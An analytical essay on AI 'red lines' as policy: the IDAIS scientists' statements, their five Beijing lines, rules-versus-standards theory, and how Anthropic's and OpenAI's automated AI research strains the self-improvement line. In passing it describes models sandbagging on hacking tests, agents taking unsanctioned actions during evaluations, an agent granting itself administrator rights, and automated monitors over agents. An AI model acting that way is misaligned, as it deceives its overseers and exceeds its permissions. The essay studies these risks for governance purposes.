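# Fixed red lines as a way to keep catastrophic AI risks on the policy agenda

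## What a red line is and why it might resist dilution

In AI policy, a red line is a specific prohibition on an AI use, behaviour or capability, meant to hold regardless of the benefits of crossing it. The idea comes largely from arms control. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban, not just management. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners, companies and governments have tried to draw similar lines for AI, often with catastrophic risk in mind. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI, not serious but more limited harms such as fraud or biased hiring.

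The usual alternative to a red line is a general statement that AI poses serious or catastrophic risks and should be safe, which doesn't name anything forbidden. In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England affirmed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that "AI should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". Four months later, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and wrote in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Beijing sentence plainly rules out a model that can copy itself to a rented server without anyone's permission, while nobody can point to a particular AI system that the Bletchley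 sentence rules out.

People use the term "red line" differently. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave their interviewees a looser definition, a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. The stricter sense, a prohibition, is the one that matters for dilution.

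### Uses and capabilities, bans and conditions

A use prohibition bars people from using an AI system in certain ways, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons. A capability prohibition bars an AI system from being able to do certain things, or from doing them by itself, such as copying itself without permission. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), using surveillance as their example. The EU's AI Act restricts how people use AI for video surveillance. A line on the system's own behaviour would go further and forbid an AI agent to spy through webcams, even when spying would help it with a legitimate request.

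The two kinds of line also work at different times. Authorities usually enforce a use prohibition by penalising violators afterwards, whereas a capability prohibition can be a design requirement that developers must meet before release. This timing matters for catastrophic risk. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in irreversible loss of control.

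Most existing prohibitions nevertheless apply to how AI systems are used. In the working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. They found that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". For example, a law against building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons applies to the person who builds one, but it leaves open whether a company may release a model that makes such weapons easier to obtain, which is known as CBRN uplift.

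The other distinction is between an absolute line and one with a safeguard condition, which turns a prohibition into a duty to add protections. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each developer writes its thresholds into a safety framework, a published policy that also covers what the company will do when a model reaches one. According to the UK government, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. But the companies define the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the word "adequately" leaves a good deal to judgement.

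The Beijing sentence has a qualification too, since it permits self-copying with human approval. An outsider with access to the records could check whether somebody gave approval. It is much harder for an outsider to determine whether a safeguard was adequate, and experts may disagree about that in good faith.

### How an agenda loses its first subject

Dilution is the loss of attention, text or resources that catastrophic risk suffers when other concerns join the same agenda. It can happen without bad faith. A small group forms around one danger, then invites more members to gain wider legitimacy, and the new members bring well-founded concerns of their own. Schwab and colleagues map only provisions meant to reduce risk, but they observe that much domestic AI policy in the same jurisdictions aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through access to computing power, skills, local-language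 systems and domestic industry. They write that "for many governments that is the more pressing half of the question". They also cite Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, who document how international AI governance has marginalized the priorities of the global majority. Those who hold these priorities would see a wider agenda as correcting that neglect.

The subjects on the agenda must then share the available time. Suppose a summit has ten hours of discussion, with five for catastrophic risk and five for cybercrime. Three more subjects are then added: jobs, child safety and access to technology. An equal split would give each subject two hours, but the new ones would probably get more because ministers already answer to voters about them. If each new subject gets two and a half hours, and the original two split the rest equally, catastrophic risk falls from five hours to one and a quarter.

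Catastrophic risk loses the most attention because it is the least immediate concern. Displaced workers and the parents of harmed children can testify, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims, and experts dispute when or whether it will come. Drafters can therefore put it off with few visible consequences. General risk language makes this easy, since a drafter can shorten "catastrophic risks" to "risks", merge that into a sentence about trustworthy AI, and defend each edit as tidying. The Bletchley Declaration shows how many subjects such a document can cover from the start. It begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and the UK government reported that countries had also agreed on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

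This argument is based on reasoning about how meetings work, and the pattern it predicts may or may not appear in drafts and agendas. One of its premises has also weakened, because loss of control is less remote to ministers now than it was in 2023. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. None of the events reported by the institute or the developers was a catastrophe.

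### The argument for a fixed line

A prohibition is harder to weaken through small edits. It fits in a sentence, so a campaigner or a diplomat can copy it intact from one document to the next and quote it back to those who signed. People also notice when it is removed, whereas hardly anyone asks who took out an adjective. If a draft in March forbids AI from launching nuclear weapons and the draft in June does not, a journalist can ask which delegation removed the clause, and somebody has to answer.

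A well-drawn line also lets outsiders check for a breach. The OECD-hosted post suggests defining conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little ambiguity remains. This method suits self-replication, which involves identifiable actions and outcomes. It works poorly for "power-seeking", because an AI system that gathers more computing power to finish a harmless task has, in some sense, sought power, and testers would need a way to tell that case from a dangerous one.

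Red lines might also make it easier for rivals to agree. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy in the Cold War, used the term focal point for a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Two strangers who must meet in New York, but can't talk beforehand, may both go to Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A flat prohibition on some AI capability could work the same way for governments that distrust each other. The scientists in Beijing proposed their lines as an "international coordination mechanism", and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Neither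 phrase is evidence that states will converge, and a focal point only helps parties that already want to coordinate.

### The argument against

People can add items to a list of red lines just as they can to a policy agenda. The IDAIS scientists called their list "non-exhaustive" and said they would build on it at later meetings. The nine examples in the World Economic Forum article begin with self-replication, computer break-ins and weapons of mass destruction, and later include defamation, the disclosure of private information and discrimination. Russell and the other contributors stress that they do not advocate every item. Still, no more than four of the nine have much to do with catastrophe, and a reader new to the list would not know which ones. If adding items is what dilutes an agenda, red lines may only move the problem from the communiqué to the list.

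The contributors test their examples for clarity, obvious unacceptability, and consistent application across places and times. Defamation and discrimination do not easily meet these tests because the law on them varies between countries. Advice on weapons of mass destruction, one of the gravest items, raises a similar difficulty. The contributors concede that what counts as useful advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

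That concession is an instance of the specification problem, in which the more exactly a line is defined to make it checkable, the further it may drift from the danger it was meant to stop. One forecaster told Field and colleagues, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can pass the benchmark without being dangerous, or be dangerous without passing it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, who support red lines, reach a similar view in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They write that any set of formal rules contains grey areas, and that an AI system could exert undue influence over masses of people through social media while keeping to every rule of the internet. They found the Beijing list "somewhat ad hoc" and proposed four lines to cover its five, adding a subject it had lacked,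 actions that target the public at large without consent.

New dangers make the difficulty worse. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026), a preprint, argues that lines drawn case by case are always reactive, because a prohibition is added only after someone discovers a dangerous output. It proposes drawing lines around the patterns of reasoning that produce dangerous outputs, which might catch more of them but would be much harder to check.

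The last objection is that an absolute demand can lose the support of people who share the worry and would have signed something milder. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies or universities, about AI systems that automate AI research. Twenty named such automation among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Almost all favoured transparency measures, but they split over red lines. One who worked at a leading company feared that "we may be actively harming ourselves" by banning a capability that turns out to be harmless. Another said that a line drawn too early handicaps useful work, while one drawn too late is useless. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

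This evidence is thin. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 agreed to be interviewed, the sample was not random, and the questions concerned one kind of line. The interviews also record opinions, and a researcher's doubts are weak evidence that a government would refuse to sign an agreement. But they do show that people can rank a danger among the most urgent and still not want a fixed prohibition against it.

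### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long argued over a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard leaves much of that for a judge to decide afterwards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule. The matching standard would be "drive safely".

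Suppose the speed limit on a motorway is 65. A driver doing 70 on a dry, empty road at noon breaks the law, while a driver doing 60 in thick fog does not, even though the second is the dangerous one. Lawyers call such a rule overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second. If the law instead said "drive safely", a court could get both cases right, but it would need evidence about the weather and traffic, it might hear that evidence only after a crash, and neither driver could have known beforehand exactly where the boundary lay.

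Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the speed limit costs 100 units to work out and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while the standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. After *n* cases the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 4*n*. They break even at thirty cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act.

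Catastrophic AI risk gives reasons to prefer both rules and standards. A judge decides what a standard means only after the event, which is too late for an engineered pandemic, and this favours a rule. But AI may also produce many dangers that nobody thought to write down, like the driver in the fog, and this favours a standard. General risk language is weaker than either. "Drive safely" works as law because courts enforce it, but no court enforces the word "safe" in the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul promise puts a standard inside a rule with the words "unless adequately mitigated", and the developer is the first to interpret that standard.

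### Five questions for the cases

Both arguments make predictions, and the attempts to draw red lines for AI since 2024 offer some chance to test them. So does an older case from climate policy, the two-degree limit on global warming. The same five questions apply to each:

1. Did the catastrophic items stay in the text from one version to the next? If they faded as fast as general risk language does, the main argument for red lines fails.
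2. Did the list grow, and with what? Another line on bioweapons is a different matter from a line on defamation.
3. Could anyone outside the organisation that made the promise check for a breach?
4. Did anyone act when an AI system or a company reached the line? Rewriting the line at that moment counts as an answer.
5. Who signed, and who stayed out? An absence may show what a strict line costs in support, provided that the absentee gave the strictness as a reason.

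The answers can only be suggestive, because there are only a few cases and they differ in author, purpose and legal force. No group of governments has negotiated the same text both with and without red lines, so there is no controlled comparison. A line may survive because powerful people backed it, regardless of its wording, and a list may grow because the dangers have grown.

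## The scientists' statements from Oxford to Shanghai, 2023 to 2025

The Beijing red lines of March 2024 came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings with different local partners each time. The Forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

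Few people signed each statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists nineteen signatories for the first. About two dozen people signed in Beijing, and just over thirty signed at the third meeting, in Venice, including at least two thirds of the Beijing signatories. Most signatories are academics, but some work in industry. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. A few work for public bodies such as the OECD and Singapore's media and technology regulator.

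In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He says Pugwash influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hopes that "disinterested scientists" can have a similar effect on AI. The professors fit that description better than the company signatories do. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.

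### Oxford: a penalty without a line

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and published its statement on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. IDAIS (2023) warned that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The signatories cited the risks that terrorists could use AI to build weapons of mass destruction and that future systems could escape human control. They also mentioned persuasive misinformation and the possibility that even well-behaved AI could destabilise existing institutions.

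The scientists asked governments to register models above a certain capability, require independent audits and track incidents. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also recommended red lines that, "if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy of it. But they didn't name any red lines, so a regulator who followed their advice wouldn't have known what should trigger a termination.

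The Beijing statement set out five red lines but left out the automatic shutdown. IDAIS instead proposed that governments register large models and hold "levers to stem distribution and operation" of dangerous ones, and that a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The five lines do not include misinformation or the destabilising of institutions, both of which appear in the Oxford text.

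### The five Beijing lines

The red line on **autonomous replication or improvement** covers unapproved self-copying, self-improvement, and the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities". It prohibits a capability, because it concerns what a system is "able to" do. Read literally, a system that could copy itself but never has would already violate it. Testers can check for this capability by giving a model access to its own files and a spare server inside a sealed environment and seeing whether it makes a working copy. Improvement is harder to observe, because someone must first decide how much help with training a successor counts. The line is already under pressure. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI, said in July 2025 that AI was showing a capacity for self-improvement.

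**Power seeking.** No AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This red line forbids a tendency to seek power when the chance arises. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's cloud account might grant itself administrator rights. The log would show the change, but whether it was "undue" depends on whether the job required those rights, and two engineers could read the same log and disagree. Growing influence is even harder to judge, because an agent that slowly wins over its users may never take a single action that clearly crosses the line.

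**Help with weapons of mass destruction.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" such weapons. This is also a capability prohibition, but the capability is measured by what people can do with the system's help. A researcher could give one group of novices an AI system and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets on a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 10 per cent of the internet group finish and 15 per cent of the AI group do. That is a rise of five percentage points, or of one half, and it is unclear whether either counts as "substantially". The word "actors" also leaves open whether to test novices or trained biologists, who may gain very different amounts. The same line forbids AI systems to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, so this half comes closest to a use prohibition.

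The scientists ruled out systems that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" and so cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Here again the line forbids a capability. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a simulated company network without help, but they have to estimate the harm a real attack would cause. "Serious" and "equivalent" are open to argument, as is "autonomously" if a person picks the target and the system does everything else.

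**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. The ban on this capability protects the others, because a model that can fool its testers can pass every other test. It is also the hardest to check, because a model that fools its testers completely will pass this test too. Testers can catch clumsier attempts, such as a model doing worse on a hacking test after reading that high scorers face restrictions. The word "consistently" allows occasional deception, but no rate is given.

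None of the five red lines has a numerical threshold. The signatories asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before systems came near them. Better methods would not settle every dispute. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls it naive to think that verification can completely remove politics from technology, and gives the placement of red lines as an example.

### Venice and Shanghai: from naming lines to enforcing them

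In Beijing, the scientists promised to build on their list of red lines at later dialogues. Six months later, in Venice, they worked on enforcement instead. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks developers to show that their systems will not cross "red lines such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". It adds no new red lines, though the signatories wrote that they still needed "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines".

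They added early-warning thresholds, which states would set at levels of capability where a model may cross a red line or come near one. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. Monitoring would continue after release.

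The other main proposal was emergency preparedness. National authorities would register models, report incidents, agree on tripwires and draw up a global contingency plan, and an international body would coordinate their work. This has some value even if the red lines fail, since a contingency plan is meant for use after someone has crossed one.

The Venice statement referred to the five red lines without listing them. This spared the drafters another argument over them, but readers had to find another document to learn what AI must never do. Futurism reported that the statement was strong on what to do about the risks but relatively vague about what they were.

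The scientists also had trouble keeping a precise spending target in their statements, even though they agreed about the danger. The Oxford and Beijing texts both call for a third of AI research and development spending to go to safety. The archived Venice text calls for new funds for safety and verification research to grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending. Gardels printed a version of the same passage that keeps the target of a third, and it is unclear which version came first.

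The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed the statement along with all four founders of the series. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the scientists asked for safety assurance from developers, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate verification, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation whose head signed the statement, notes that much of it echoed the earlier ones. The main change was a warning that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", whereas the earlier statements had put the danger largely in the future.

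That comes close to announcing a breach of the Beijing line on deception but stops short, because a model can undermine its creators' efforts some of the time without doing so "consistently". The Shanghai lines concern "actions AI must never take", while four of the five Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do or help others do. An action is easier to verify than a capability, but only after it has happened. Neither the organisers' summary nor Concordia AI's account mentions any addition to the Beijing list.

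### London, 2026: the lines drop out of the text

A fifth dialogue, on AI-enabled attacks, followed at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the same four founders among the signatories, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement. The statement does not use the words "red line". It deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentions loss of control only in its final paragraph, as one of the risks ahead. It does not mention self-replication, power seeking or deception.

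The London text is hard to reconcile with the Beijing one, even on the dangers both cover. In 2024 the scientists wrote that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. In 2026 they wrote that some frontier systems can execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. They also reported "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation" compared with internet access alone. They asked for stronger infrastructure, identity checks, better safeguards, and capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release under a legal compact, but did not ask anyone to withdraw the models. They added that the delays "are not necessarily permanent".

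When systems approached two of the red lines, the dialogues moved from prohibition to something closer to a requirement for safeguards. There are innocent explanations for this. A person may still direct the cyberattacks in question, in which case they are not carried out "autonomously", and writing a virology protocol is not designing a weapon. The organisers had also chosen misuse as the topic, so the omission of self-replication does not show that anyone changed their mind. But a red line does little to keep a risk on the agenda if the scientists who drew it leave it out when it becomes relevant.

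### Was it the form or the group?

All five statements stayed on catastrophic risk. None expanded to cover jobs, biased decisions or child safety, and any mention of access to technology is limited to a clause, such as the Beijing statement's wish for "broad access to the benefits". This is weak evidence that red lines resist dilution, because the Oxford statement named no red lines and the London statement did not use the term, yet both were about as narrow as the Beijing one. A simpler explanation is that the same few people, who already agreed about what mattered most, kept writing the texts.

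The Venice meeting included people with other interests, among them Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. But according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants developed the statement in the first half of the event, then presented it to the policy experts, who joined for the latter part. Robinson signed the statement, which doesn't mention human rights. It might have looked different if she and others like her had been there for the drafting.

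Other groups have discussed or proposed red lines on other subjects. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a 2025 meeting in Athens discussed red lines on psychological exploitation and children's safety, lethal autonomous weapons, and human rights and justice. These ideas had notable support but not full consensus. In July 2026, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital called in *Drawing the Line* (2026) for red lines against AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Many of these harms are serious, and some people would put them first, but their inclusion shows that using the term "red line" did not limit these groups to catastrophic risks.

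Some of the same scientists write about more subjects in other settings. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists labour market effects and risks to human autonomy among the report's subjects, alongside biological risks and loss of control. Bengio presumably had the same worries at each meeting, but he had been given a different job and had a different number of people to satisfy.

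The list format may still have helped a little, but only as long as somebody chose to cite the list. A writer can carry all five Beijing lines into a new document by citing them, as the Venice statement did, which would be harder to do with the Oxford warning.

### What officials did with the list

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' press release, reports that "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but does not name the officials or report any commitments. Zhang, one of the dialogues' founders, made a stronger claim in Venice. He said many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in writing policy, but he did not name a policy.

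Chinese official texts have mostly described AI risks in general terms. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published four months after the Beijing meeting, opens with a call for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official remarks, includes two quotations from the foreign ministry, neither of which names anything to be forbidden. In October 2023, before the list of red lines existed, the ministry supported an international institution under the UN. In July 2025, after the list, it wanted "a widely recognized safety governance framework".

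Officials may not have wanted much more. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that motivation to address catastrophic risk within China might be limited, "as elsewhere", and that leaders' immediate priority was innovation and economic growth. It proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang said there that humanity should always control AI, and organisers released an action plan with detailed proposals on testing and emergency response but no clear way to carry them out. Hinton met a Politburo member and a vice minister of science, but the official summaries do not reveal which risks they discussed.

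China's official language has since moved closer to the scientists' main fear. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". He was answering questions about warnings from the American AI industry, so little of this change can be credited to the Beijing list.

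The clearest case of someone presenting the red lines to governments outside China came at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the ministers' session that the dialogue in Beijing had agreed on five red lines, and called for international testing for early signs that a model was approaching one. He also proposed response protocols, such as more human oversight until a developer proves a system safe. The companies at Seoul promised to set their own thresholds instead. The dialogues' own accounts report no reaction from a Western government comparable to the enthusiasm in Beijing.

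The list has had more influence on documents than on government policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites both the Oxford and Beijing statements, and the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* drew on the Beijing list in 2025. Not all of this support is independent. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research, names a steering committee of fourteen, eight of whom had signed at least one of the dialogues' statements.

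The most practical follow-up to the statements came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-host of the 2025 dialogue. That July, it published a risk framework with Concordia AI. A companion report described tests of eighteen models for signs that they had reached the framework's red lines or the warning levels below them. According to Concordia AI, the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception, all close to the Beijing list. It also covers persuasion and manipulation, and collusion between AI systems. It has no separate category for power seeking, the most vaguely worded of the five Beijing red lines.

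## The line against AI that copies or improves itself

Leading AI companies are now working towards something close to what the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid. The scientists' red line rules out any AI system that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and it also covers building a successor at least as capable. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it aims to build an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision and enable "iterative improvements".

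The Beijing sentence requires both human approval and human assistance. Suppose a manager tells a model to train a better version of itself, and the model does all the work. She has approved the improvement but not assisted with it, so on a plain reading the model has crossed the line. Her company could reply that it assisted by choosing the goal and paying for the chips. The sentence doesn't specify how much of the work people must do, and at least three readings are plausible. The line could forbid AI from writing the code that trains its successor, from leading the research even under human supervision, or only from improving itself with no human involved.

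### Three readings and the figures for 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Some of this code runs products and has nothing to do with training. But if the line forbids AI from writing code for its successor, Anthropic has almost certainly crossed it.

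Anthropic could still say it complies with the Beijing text, because engineers direct the work and review the results. But their role in approving changes is shrinking. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged, and the company describes human review as a new bottleneck.

A red line against AI-led research would have become harder to maintain between February and August 2026. Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), devised by the research group Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in this sense in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

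An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows what such research can look like. The company gave several Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

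OpenAI's claim is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as leading. The company says that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people there decide what needs doing and several agents take on bounded pieces of it. OpenAI has therefore crossed this version of the line if leading means doing a few days' work unaided, but not if it means choosing the question.

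It is also unclear what "explicit human approval" means when agents work at this scale. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Software therefore approves nearly every step in projects that people have approved. Under the Beijing sentence, a regulator could either accept or reject this as human approval. According to The Future Society, experts at the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025 thought governments and companies would probably cite national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough.

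**No human in the loop.** At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would find a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic says that Claude does this in none of the work it measured. Another Anthropic study, cited in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that the company's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028, but that system is also supposed to work under supervision. By the companies' accounts, no system has crossed the line on this reading.

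But the Beijing line concerns what a system is "able to" do, while Anthropic's scale describes how the company organises its work. If Anthropic kept an engineer on every project out of caution, its work would stay below AL5 even after the models stopped needing the engineer. Testing whether the models still needed the engineer would mean removing the engineer, and the line is meant to prevent that experiment.

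### The companies measure themselves

All these figures come from the companies. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built its index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relies on its own models to judge how much work its models do, though this might be the only practical way to rate so many tasks. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which set and defined its own goal, then announced that it had met it.

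Some of the numbers also measure less than they appear to. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. But The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI reached the figure by converting the agents' running time into eight-hour days, so an agent that spends a day on a useless idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. Anthropic also warns that counting lines of code overstates productivity gains.

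Companies may now have reasons to overstate their progress, since investors like it, but if a high score could halt a project, they would have reasons to understate the score. Outside checks would then matter more, and few exist. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and that it may be hard to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or to rule one out. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators much the same access to internal systems and data as its employees have.

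### What the researchers told Field and colleagues

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about this kind of line before most of these figures existed. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked whether any red line on automated AI research should trigger a big response. They also asked some participants about a treaty against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, quoting the Beijing wording where it was relevant.

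The researchers mostly agreed on the danger. Eighteen said automated research would amplify other AI risks, and seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. The researchers were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems in making one work. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often unprompted. One of them wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as things developed.

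Field and colleagues' sorting of these views warrants caution. The first author identified the themes alone, with no second person to check them, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions on questions such as this one. The team recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal networks or recommendations from other participants.

Of the difficulties with this line, the **specification problem** has held up best. Suppose that in early 2025 a regulator had tried to stop runaway self-improvement by banning any AI system from writing more than half of its developer's merged code, a limit that an auditor could verify. Anthropic would have crossed that limit by May 2026 at the latest. Its engineers would still have been setting the goals, so the regulator would have stopped the company for something other than runaway self-improvement. The company could also have got back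 under the limit by asking staff to retype what Claude suggested. Another developer whose model wrote only a tenth of the code would have complied, even if that model had invented the training method that made its successor uncontrollable.

The regulator could go back to forbidding "autonomous self-improvement", which is much closer to the danger, but then an auditor would not know what to look for. Field and colleagues note that the term is so ambiguous that even a compiler optimisation could count. Programmers have long used compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run, to build faster versions of the same compilers, and nobody wants to ban that. The experts in London saw a related problem. AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on how much they may help will look arbitrary to the people it stops.

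The researchers also worried about **verification and enforcement**. A participant at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare to get people to verify" that they were keeping to the rules, and some thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. The public could not test those systems, so inspectors would have to look for breaches inside the company.

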